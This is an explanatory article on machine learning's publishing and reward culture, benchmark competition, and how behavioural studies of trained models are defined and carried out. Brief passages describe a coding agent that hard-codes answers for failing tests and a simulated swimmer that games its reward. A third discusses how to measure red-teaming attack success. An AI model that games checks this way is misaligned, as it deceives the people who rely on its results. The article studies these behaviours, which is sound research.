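# Machine learning's research culture and the study of how trained models behave

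## How machine learning research is published and rewarded

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mostly at a few large annual conferences, and acceptance there counts towards degrees, jobs and promotions. Since at least 2018, critics inside the field have argued that this system favours people who build new models and beat earlier results over people who find out what existing models do. Competition over measured results is now ordinary, but it began as a remedy for an earlier problem.

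### What researchers build and measure

To build a program that names the breed of dog in a photograph, a developer starts with an architecture, the layout of mathematical operations that turn the photograph's pixels into a score for each breed. Those operations contain many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start out random. During training, the developer runs batches of labelled photographs through the program, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. When training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and the result is a trained model that anyone with a copy can run on new photographs. Because the developer never wrote a rule for spaniels, nobody can tell from the code how the model will label a spaniel standing in snow.

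The developer also has to choose the hyperparameters, which *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) defines as the parameters that a researcher must specify because the program does not learn them from the data. The size of each nudge is one. The paper also counts the number of layers of operations and the number of units in each layer, so by its definition much of an architecture consists of hyperparameters. Researchers often use the word only for the training settings. All these choices affect the result, and an old method can beat a new one if it is tuned more carefully.

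To find out how well the classifier works, the developer tests it on photographs that weren't used in training. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the usual procedure to a few steps: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let their builders compete. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test items with a scoring rule. The ranking is called a leaderboard, and the best result so far is called the state of the art. A baseline is the earlier or simpler method that a team compares with its own.

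Suppose a team rearranges a classifier's architecture and also adds a mirror image of every training photograph. The new classifier identifies the breed correctly in 93 percent of photographs, compared with 90 percent for the baseline, but that score doesn't show which change caused the improvement. To find out, the team can run an ablation study, retraining the model with one change removed at a time. If the classifier scores 92.8 percent with only the mirrored photographs and 90.2 percent with only the new architecture, then the architecture contributes almost nothing, even if the paper's title emphasizes it.

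A method paper's main contribution is a new model, architecture or training technique. A behavioural study establishes regularities in what a trained model outputs under chosen inputs, whether or not the model gets any better. For example, a researcher might test a dog classifier, without changing it, on photographs of the same spaniel on grass and on carpet, and discover that the grass changes the answer. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues examined models with state-of-the-art scores at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found that the models were often picking up features particular to a hospital, such as the presence of medical devices, although the scores alone gave no sign of this.

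### How a paper gets into a conference

Computer scientists treat a selective conference much as biologists treat a selective journal. Three conferences dominate machine learning: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS is the largest. Around 600 scientists attended the first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, and its proceedings contained 90 papers. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts attendance in December 2026 at about 35,000, across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

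Conference submissions follow a fixed calendar. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set May 6 as the deadline for full papers. A few reviewers, many of whom had also submitted papers, then read each one and had from May 29 to June 25 to write their reports. In July an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviewers for a batch of papers, wrote an initial overall assessment. Authors could respond to the criticisms from July 27 to August 3, and they learned the outcome on September 24. A conference makes one decision, whereas a journal editor can send a manuscript back for a year of revisions. Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference on the calendar.

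At ICML, area chairs weigh a submission's contribution and importance relative to prior work before recommending acceptance or rejection. Benchmark scores are convenient for this because even a reviewer who knows little about dog classifiers, for example, can see that a score of 93 is higher than 90.

Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown very fast. NeurIPS received 1,420 in 2013, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, a third-party table, and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its acceptance rate stayed between about 20 and 26 percent throughout. ICML's submissions doubled in a single year, from the 12,107 in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* to the 24,661 that ICML (2026) reported in its fact sheet. ICLR's submissions rose by about two thirds, based on the figures in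 its 2026 fact sheet.

| Conference | Submissions, 2025 | Accepted, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 (24.5%) | — | 7,896 |
| ICML | 12,107 | 3,260 (26.9%) | 24,661 | 6,552 (26.6%) |
| ICLR | 11,603 | 3,704 (31.9%) | 19,525 | 5,355 (27.4%) |

Together the three conferences accepted about 19,800 papers in 2026, up from about 12,250 in 2025. Acceptance rates depend on which papers are counted. In its retrospective on the 2026 reviews, ICLR (2026) reported 5,042 withdrawn papers and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, 39 percent were accepted. The official rate of 27.4 percent is lower because it is calculated from all valid submissions.

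ICLR 2027 appears to have drawn even more submissions. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) wrote on social media in October that it had received 60,000, above a screenshot of a table giving 55,972. Neither number is official. If either is roughly right, ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier years combined, despite new limits of 20 papers per author and one for newcomers.

Growth on this scale affects the quality of decisions. NeurIPS 2025 needed 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, and the programme chairs, who make the final decisions, conceded that the larger numbers made reviewing noisier. They had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and the reviewer pool did not always cover new topics such as large language models. Where reviewers disagreed, the programme chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair, which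 sometimes meant rejecting a paper with high scores. They also noticed reviewers raising scores just to end an argument with authors, while staying silent or critical in private. The programme chairs said that venue space had a negligible effect on decisions, since they accepted fewer papers than the building could hold.

An area chair's account makes it easier to see how much depends on a small group of people. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao describes handling 16 papers and recommending one. At the conference-wide rate, a batch that size would yield about four. With only 16 papers, the batch may just have been weak.

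Authors put up with these odds because accepted papers help them get doctoral places and jobs. Doctoral programmes, universities and company laboratories have more applicants than they can judge by reading the work, and a list of papers at well-known conferences is a quick substitute that someone outside the speciality can use. Undergraduates already face this pressure. Hou (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (roughly, "A 'slow research' appeal and the undergraduates who can't slow down"), reports on an appeal to university teachers in China not to judge applicants for graduate places by how many papers they have. The appeal is indirect evidence that some teachers count papers when they choose students, but it doesn't show how much weight they give the count. Funding agencies also ask for publication records, though the influence of conference papers on grants is harder to document. The rules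 and habits by which a field hands out publication, citations, jobs, money and prestige make up its reward structure.

### How competition on benchmarks became the norm

In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (1988), Paul Cohen and Adele Howe objected that papers in artificial intelligence rarely reported performance at all. A reader who learns only how a program works, with perhaps an example or two, can't tell whether it works better than the previous one. Shared tests with published scores were therefore a reform. They let strangers check a claim and judge an unknown student's method by the same standard as a famous laboratory's.

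Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, in the field then known as pattern recognition. Researchers made some use of them in the 1960s and almost none in the 1970s, then revived them in the late 1980s, at about the time Cohen and Howe were writing. In the 1990s the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets, let researchers run rival algorithms on the same data. Biecek and colleagues note that critics were already warning that it encouraged incremental papers in pursuit of marginal gains. Larger and more specialised tests took hold in the 2000s: MNIST for recognising handwritten digits, the Penn Treebank for analysing the grammar of sentences, and the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Machine learning researchers put the test data online for everyone to use, whereas statisticians would have kept it private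 so that nobody could tailor a model to it.

The 2012 ImageNet contest is the event most people in the field remember. ImageNet is a database of over 14 million images, and from 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual competition to sort photographs into categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple connected units). It got 15.3 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Soon afterwards, large numbers of researchers took up deep learning, the use of such networks.

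A gap of that size is hard to dispute, and it moved a sceptical field towards a method that many had written off. According to Dotan and Milli, the contest also changed how researchers evaluated models from then on, favouring settings with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. A method's success on one benchmark can therefore influence how later methods are tested.

For the rest of the decade, researchers judged progress in computer vision largely by leaderboards. CIFAR-10, a much smaller test made of tiny pictures in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships, appears in more than 15,000 papers by the count Hardt cites. Language researchers adopted the same approach. SQuAD, from 2016, tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage of text. GLUE combined several language tasks into one score in 2018, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed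 only a year later.

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text, changed benchmark competition again because one model can attempt almost any task described in words. Benchmark designers responded by combining many subjects in one test. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt observes that the heads of technology companies now recite their MMLU results to shareholders. A high score therefore has commercial as well as academic value. Hardt accepts most of the standard criticisms of benchmarks but still credits leaderboard competition with most of the field's advances.

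### The disputed claim

The critics' argument has three premises. The first is that the field rewards "wins", the term D. Sculley and colleagues used in 2018 for demonstrations that a new method beats earlier ones on a task or benchmark. The second is that behavioural studies seldom produce wins. A researcher who finds that a dog classifier relies on the grass, for example, has not improved on an earlier score. The third is that researchers follow rewards when they choose questions for themselves and their students. If these premises are true, researchers carry out fewer behavioural studies than they would under a different reward structure, and the critics conclude that they carry out too few. Biecek and colleagues make the same case in 2026, writing that reliance on state-of-the-art results "rewards building the next model more than understanding the current one". The dispute is mainly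 over what reviewers, employers and readers value in practice rather than over written rules, since NeurIPS expressly encourages in-depth analysis of the limitations and behaviour of existing methods. It is also over whether fewer studies means too few, which depends on what the missing studies would have been worth and what the field would have given up to get them.

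## What counts as a behavioural study of a trained model

Anyone who claims that machine learning produces too few behavioural studies needs a way to identify them. In short, a behavioural study examines regularities in a trained model's outputs. This definition is enough for clear cases, but it is less helpful when a regularity is so weak that it predicts almost nothing, or when a paper examines outputs, internal workings and training methods together.

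### Machines as a subject for behavioural science

The usual starting point is *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in Nature by 23 authors from computer science, economics, biology and other fields. They proposed studying intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors". By "actors" they didn't mean that machines bear moral responsibility. They pointed out that although a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, it is still useful to know when dogs bite.

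The 2019 paper "Machine behaviour" uses four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen asked what triggers and produces a behaviour (mechanism), how the individual acquired it (development), which consequences keep it going (function) and how it arose from earlier forms (evolution). Each question has an answer for a bird's song, and all four answers can be true at once.

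In the dog classifier that relies on grass, the mechanism is whatever in the green background raises the score for "spaniel". The training photographs explain how the reliance developed, if owners mostly photographed their spaniels outdoors. As for function, the reliance persists because it doesn't lower accuracy on test photographs full of the same lawns, so the developer has no reason to remove it. The developer may also have inherited it by reusing an older dataset, which is a matter of evolution. Rahwan and colleagues thought that computer scientists had made substantial progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution. Their examples of function are commercial: firms copy a trading program that makes money, and a website that doesn't maximise its users' engagement may go out of business.

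A researcher can put one machine through different conditions or several machines through the same condition. Both designs are routine in psychology, but in 2019 most of the people studying machines had built them. Rahwan and colleagues described these builders as "typically not trained behaviourists", who rarely receive formal instruction in experimental methods, sampling or causal inference from observational data. They added that few behavioural scientists can judge whether an AI technique suits its task. They offer no survey to support either claim, and they were trying to establish a field, but their description of computer science training is plausible.

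Builders also tend to check whether a machine does its intended job, which can leave other patterns unnoticed. Rahwan gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Suppose self-driving cars eliminate 90 percent of fatal accidents, but one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. Engineers who certify each car against performance benchmarks would have no reason to look for this difference. Rahwan also said in the interview that machines at about the level of a washing machine are too simple to be interesting subjects, because engineers can predict nearly all of their functions and faults from the design. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a trained image classifier that completely from its design.

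It is less clear whether behavioural research includes studying a model's internal mechanisms. The Nature review counts mechanism among its four questions and calls for more work on methods of interpretation. In *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Rahwan and Cebrian defined the field more narrowly, as observation and experiment "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms". The narrower definition is more useful for judging the complaint about research culture, because it isolates work that needs no new model and often requires only the ability to send queries. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) similarly emphasises what AI agents do in practice, as a complement to model-centred research.

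The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the definition from the Nature review and adds that what counts as behaviour depends on what the system can do and on the scope of the research. A chatbot's behaviour is what it writes, but a language model connected to a shop's website also clicks, compares and buys, and a researcher can look for regularities in any of those actions.

### How much a regularity explains

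Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A model M takes an input from a set X and some randomness from a set R, and returns an output in a set Y:

M: X × R → Y

A behaviour B takes the same input and returns a feature from a set F:

B: X → F

If M draws pictures from descriptions, for example, B might take a description and return the probability that the picture will contain a dog. In ordinary speech a behaviour is something the model does. Here it is a rule that predicts some aspect of what the model does, and its explanatory value is the mutual information between the rule and the model's output:

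I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

H(M) is the entropy of the output, which measures in bits how uncertain someone is before seeing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(M | B) is the average uncertainty that remains once that person knows what the rule predicts.

One of the paper's examples is the repetition loop, in which a language model writes the same phrase over and over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model falls into loops on 30 percent of prompts. Someone who knows only that figure has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the next prompt will cause a loop. A researcher then notices that half of all prompts ask for a list, and that 55 percent of those cause loops, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The uncertainty is 0.99 bits for list prompts and 0.29 bits for the others, which averages 0.64. Whether a prompt asks for a list therefore explains 0.24 bits, a little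 over a quarter of the original uncertainty.

This calculation covers a single yes-or-no feature. In the definition, H(M) covers the whole output, including every choice of word, so a rule about loops would account for only a tiny share of it. The rule's explanatory value also depends on which inputs people send. If only a tenth of prompts asked for lists, with the same loop rates in each group, the rule would explain 0.11 bits instead of 0.24. Holtzman and colleagues therefore measure explanatory value relative to a stated distribution of inputs. At one extreme, they consider a distribution in which all possible inputs are equally likely. Most of those inputs are gibberish, so rules based on features of human language would explain little of how the model responds to them.

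Mutual information alone would reward a useless answer. If a model always responds to a prompt in the same way, the best predictor of the model is a copy of the model, which explains everything and teaches nobody anything. The paper therefore also charges for the length of the rule, and looks for the behaviour that minimises

|C(B)| + α H(M | B)

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and α sets how heavily the remaining uncertainty counts. To continue the illustration, suppose that the rule about lists takes 50 bits to write, that the model uses no randomness and that α is 1,000, as if the researcher had to record what happened on 1,000 prompts.

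| Explanation | Bits to write it | Uncertainty left (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 880 | 880 |
| Prompts asking for a list are riskier | 50 | 640 | 690 |
| A record of every prompt's outcome | 880 | 0 | 880 |

The rule is the best choice because it is short and still predicts something. With only 100 prompts, it would take 114 bits, compared with 88 for no rule, so it wouldn't be worth stating.

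Researchers can benefit from the definition without calculating these quantities, and Holtzman and colleagues themselves refer to it sparingly. In practice, it serves as a standard under which one bizarre output is an anecdote until somebody can say which other inputs will produce something similar. The formula has no term for whether the finding helps anyone build a better model.

### Benchmarks, internals and theory

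In both a benchmark and a behavioural study, researchers give a trained model chosen inputs and record its outputs, so the difference must lie in what they do with the outputs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a benchmark of 1,000 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers. The researcher wants to measure mathematical ability and reduces the model's answers to a score, such as the proportion correct. A model can score well by using a shortcut, or fail because of an incidental difficulty in the task.

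Holtzman and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure performance but rarely help researchers discover behaviour. Their best example is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which would summarise an article if the user typed "TL;DR" after it. Researchers noticed this by looking at what the model wrote, and only afterwards tested it on benchmarks. Scores can also hide how a model succeeds. SNLI, a well-known language benchmark, tests whether a model can identify how a second sentence relates to a first, such as by following from it or contradicting it. Researchers later found that models could do well on it without seeing the first sentence. Holtzman and colleagues concede that an unexpected gap between two scores can suggest where to look, and that benchmarks are still the best way to compare results between laboratories.

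Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the argument more exactly in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. Suppose two coding agents each repair a faulty program, and both repairs pass every test, but one agent has written special answers for the failing cases while the other has corrected the underlying fault. Because their scores are equal, the score does not "identify" the property that matters, which is the strategy. A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs whenever the strategies differ, which here might be the size and structure of the edits. The problem is older than language models. Cherep and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a crude controller that could only switch fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks, though such switching can damage a real machine. They would keep competitive testing, which they consider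 effective when the score does identify the property of interest.

Trying out prompts isn't always behavioural research either. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that works best for a particular model and task, from "prompt science", which uses inputs to discover and confirm regularities in outputs. The claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics problems is prompt science because someone could show it to be false. A company that adjusts its customer-service bot's instructions until complaints fall is doing prompt engineering, because it isn't making a claim of this kind.

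Interpretability research examines a network's internal calculations, and it can establish different kinds of fact from behavioural research, as two examples in Holtzman and Tan's paper show. McCoy and colleagues tested a language model on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. This regularity in its outputs is a clue to where the ability came from. Nanda and colleagues analysed the internal workings of small networks that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and found that the networks turned addition into rotation around a circle. Later research found that networks can learn more than one strategy for the same task. If two networks get every sum right, researchers can't tell from the answers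 alone which strategy each one uses.

Holtzman and colleagues would still study behaviour first, since a researcher who doesn't know what a model does has little idea what to look for inside it. In their main example, researchers first noticed that language models could copy phrases from earlier in a text, and others later found the components responsible. Holtzman and Tan go further and say that interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already held, though the clock-face result is some evidence against this.

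A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but a behavioural finding has been shown only for the models and inputs tested, and may not hold for others.

### Hard cases

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model go wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. Changes too small to notice made AlexNet label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". This is a behavioural study rather than interpretability research because it found a regularity in networks' outputs, even though the search used the network's internal calculations. The team succeeded with every image it tried, and some of the altered images also fooled networks that had played no part in the search. Handwritten digits altered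 to fool one small network caused a second, similar network to misread 20.3 percent of them, while larger random noise caused the second network no errors. When digits were altered to fool the second network, the first misread only 6.6 percent.

The same paper examined individual units inside networks. It also tried adding altered images to the training data, which brought one network's error rate on digits below 1.2 percent, compared with around 1.3 percent for the best alternative method. The paper therefore contains a behavioural study, interpretability research and the beginnings of a method paper. Individual findings are fairly easy to sort into these categories, but classifying a whole paper requires deciding which finding is the main one.

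Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some arise this way and adds a second kind, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters. Both kinds are behaviour, but a researcher who tests a single model can't easily tell them apart, and so can't tell whether the finding will hold for another model trained on the same data.

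Networks that fit random labels are a harder case. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the correct labels on the CIFAR-10 pictures with random ones and trained standard networks on them. One network learned all the random training labels and got 9.78 percent of the test pictures right, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. With the true labels, the same architecture reached about 89 percent. The network was evidently large enough to memorise its training set, so limited capacity could not explain why it usually did well on new pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle.

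Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each made of d numbers. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 numbers, that comes to 103,072 parameters, while the network in the experiment had about 1.6 million. The theorem shows that a suitable setting of the parameters exists, but the experiment was needed to find out whether ordinary training would reach one.

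The experiment describes a training procedure, since nobody was interested in the useless classifiers it produced, so strictly it falls outside the definition of a behavioural study. It is closely related, though, because it examines how an existing method behaves and beats no earlier score, so it would be exposed to the same incentives. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) comes closer to the definition because it studies the trained networks themselves. When these networks were trained further on new images, the earlier training on random labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

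Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to an ablation study. They switched off two standard training aids, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large parameters, and accuracy on test pictures fell from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. They concluded that these aids improve performance but cannot be the main reason that networks classify new pictures well. In a method paper, researchers usually use such a comparison to show that their new component improved the score. That makes it a study of the training recipe, and counting it as behavioural would make most careful method papers behavioural studies. It would count if the researchers also examined which outputs had changed, for example whether a dog classifier trained without mirrored photographs made more mistakes on dogs facing left.

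In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful or forbidden output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the result is often an "existence proof", a valuable example of something undesirable the model can do, without a measurement of how often it does it. Such an example is the start of a behavioural study. Many teams do report an attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that worked, but the rate depends on the attacks as well as on the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar point about failed attacks, whose value as evidence depends on the procedure used. Suppose a procedure succeeds 90 percent of the time against models known to have a dangerous ability and 1 percent of the time against models without it. A failure is then about ten times likelier if the ability is absent. If the procedure works only 5 percent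 of the time even when the ability is present, a failure is almost no evidence that the ability is absent. Few red teams report a test against a model known to have the ability, so readers often can't tell how strong the evidence from failed attacks is.

The last case is a benchmark built around failures its designers already knew about. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group got it wrong. The final 544 questions form families of four close variants, and the main ranking orders 18 models by how often they answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4 percent. So far this is an ordinary benchmark with a demanding scoring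 rule.

The analysis that follows the ranking is behavioural. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent of families, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if its failures on the four variants were unrelated. Failing one question is therefore a weak predictor of whether the model will fail a near-copy, so its failures are hard to explain as simply a missing skill. When the researchers had the model reason less before answering, its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. In 8 percent of wrong answers across all the models, the model had accepted a false premise or had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail.

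The way the benchmark was made limits these findings. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for models, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes of the wrong answers, although it was one of the 18 models tested. A second model agreed with it in 84 percent of cases. Both attributed nearly three quarters of the errors to visual perception, but 58 percent of the questions include a picture, so the choice of questions accounts for some of that share.

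## Sculley and colleagues on the reward for beating earlier methods

Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Winner's Curse?* that reviewers generally look for a win over earlier methods, so authors need at least one clear win to get a paper accepted. They objected that the goal of science "is not wins, but knowledge". Such a preference would put behavioural findings at a disadvantage, because they usually don't change any leaderboard. The four authors worked at Google and presented this short position paper at an ICLR workshop in Vancouver. They considered the field's pace extraordinary, but thought that its experiments had not become more rigorous to match and that this had sometimes slowed progress. They argued from examples and their own experience, and didn't sample accepted papers to find out how many contained a win.

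### The alchemy dispute

One of the four, Ali Rahimi, had started the argument in public a few months earlier. In December 2017 Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the NeurIPS test of time award for a paper they had presented there ten years before. Rahimi said in the acceptance talk that machine learning had become a form of alchemy, because researchers didn't know why some of their algorithms worked and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to Matthew Hutson's news story in Science, *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018). Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as saying that "alchemy is fine" for a photo-sharing service, but Rahimi worried that society had come to depend on machine learning for more serious things.

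Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, found the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that working devices have almost always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also had an older grievance, that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, although the networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

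Rahimi and Recht mostly wanted better experiments, whereas that is a good answer to someone who wants more theorems. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they complained that empiricism had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or "trying things until they work". They wanted researchers to work like physicists who run controlled experiments to explain something puzzling, and they denied wanting the field to slow down. A blog post from the week of the talk, *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), had already observed that LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi had not made.

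The addendum also corrected one of the talk's examples. Rahimi had described a case in which changing how a program rounded numbers ruined its training, and he took this as a sign that the standard training procedure was fragile and poorly understood. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary bug in which the program rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1, which made it divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht stood by their other examples, but the episode illustrates the value of the kind of checking they were asking for.

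LeCun's other concern doesn't depend on what Rahimi meant by rigour. He told Science that moving too much effort from new techniques to understanding could slow innovation and discourage people from using AI. Recht replied that the field needs both. In the abstract for a later talk at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* workshop, LeCun agreed that the field would benefit greatly from better theoretical understanding. The two sides still disagreed about how much effort each kind of work should get, and neither had a way to calculate it.

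### Why researchers chase wins

In *Winner's Curse?* Rahimi and his coauthors turned from how researchers explain their results to how the field rewards them for beating earlier methods. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, had the same impression. He told *Science* that a paper was more likely to be published if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it helped explain the software's inner workings.

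Sculley and colleagues blamed several features of the field. One was that researchers had come to treat empirical studies as contests. A team that thinks this way has little reason to keep experimenting once its new method is ahead, because another experiment is more likely to shrink the lead than to improve the paper. Another was unequal computing power. A large company can try thousands of settings, while a university group may manage a dozen for its new method and copy the baseline's score from someone else's paper.

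Fear of being scooped makes this worse, since a rival may publish while a researcher spends a month tuning a baseline. The field had also grown faster than its supply of trained reviewers, who are needed to judge whether a comparison was fair. Many groups were testing ideas on the same benchmarks in parallel, so somebody was likely to get a good score by luck.

All of this is plausible, but Sculley and colleagues didn't measure any of it or try to work out which cause matters most. The pressure on reviewers, at least, has grown since then along with the number of submissions.

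### Four attempts to repeat the contest

*Winner's Curse?* draws its evidence mainly from recent studies that compared methods again under fairer or more varied conditions. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested three designs for predicting the next word in a text. The oldest was the LSTM, a kind of network from 1997. The other two were the Recurrent Highway Network, which people had designed, and NAS, which a search program had picked from thousands of candidates. (Sculley and colleagues mistakenly credit this study to Henderson, who led a different one.)

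Melis and colleagues gave each design the same parameter budget and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table gives Penn Treebank results for models with about 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Best earlier result | Result after equal tuning |
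|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design, the LSTM, moved from last place to first. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached a perplexity of 59.6, beating the 62.4 of the best published NAS model, which had 54 million. Some of the improvement came from newer techniques that stop a network from memorising its training text. When the researchers removed one of these, the large LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5. But they had used the same techniques on the competing designs. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the LSTM didn't beat the published Recurrent Highway Network, though the team had trained its models for only about a tenth as long.

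Melis and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had tuned it more thoroughly than others had tuned LSTMs. They called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". It can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher adjusts a new method every day for months and may run the baseline only once.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the GAN and one method of another type. They used almost the same architecture for all of them and tried 100 random settings for each method on each of four sets of pictures. They then retrained the best settings 50 times each from different random starting points. Repeating the experiments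 would take one graphics processor almost seven years.

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most versions reach similar scores with enough tuning, and they found no evidence that any newer version consistently beats an early form from 2014. A "bad" method with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. On average, though, the newer versions did slightly better than that conclusion suggests. On the standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, a 2017 version called WGAN had a better average than the 2014 form on all four sets of pictures. The difference was trivial on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8), small on CIFAR-10 (55.2 against 58.5) and larger on photographs of celebrities (41.3 against 55.0). Lucic and colleagues also warned that larger architectures or more complex pictures might widen the differences between the methods.

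Chance plays a bigger part in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied four algorithms that control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged "half cheetah" that gets points for running. They trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's chance choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed as if they had come from two different algorithms, and a standard test gave a probability of 0.0016 for a difference of that size. Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Still, Henderson and colleagues noted that some published papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only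 the best few.

Henderson and colleagues also ran three publicly available implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO. With the same settings, the three averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the half cheetah. A researcher who compared a new method with the weakest implementation, deliberately or by accident, could therefore get an undeserved win without changing any settings. The choice of task also mattered. Of the four algorithms, DDPG scored highest at running, with 5,037 points, and lowest at swimming, with 31 points to TRPO's 214.

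In the swimming task, a simulated swimmer could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly. This looked like successful learning on a graph, but the researchers recognised the problem from videos of the swimmer.

The last of the four studies is about programs that must make choices while they are still learning. A news site, for example, picks a story for each visitor and learns whether the visitor clicks, but never finds out whether another story would have done better. It has to balance showing stories that have worked against trying others. In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared many ways of estimating the uncertainty that guides this balance. They used eight problems built from real data and an artificial one that requires a lot of exploration, and ran each experiment 50 times.

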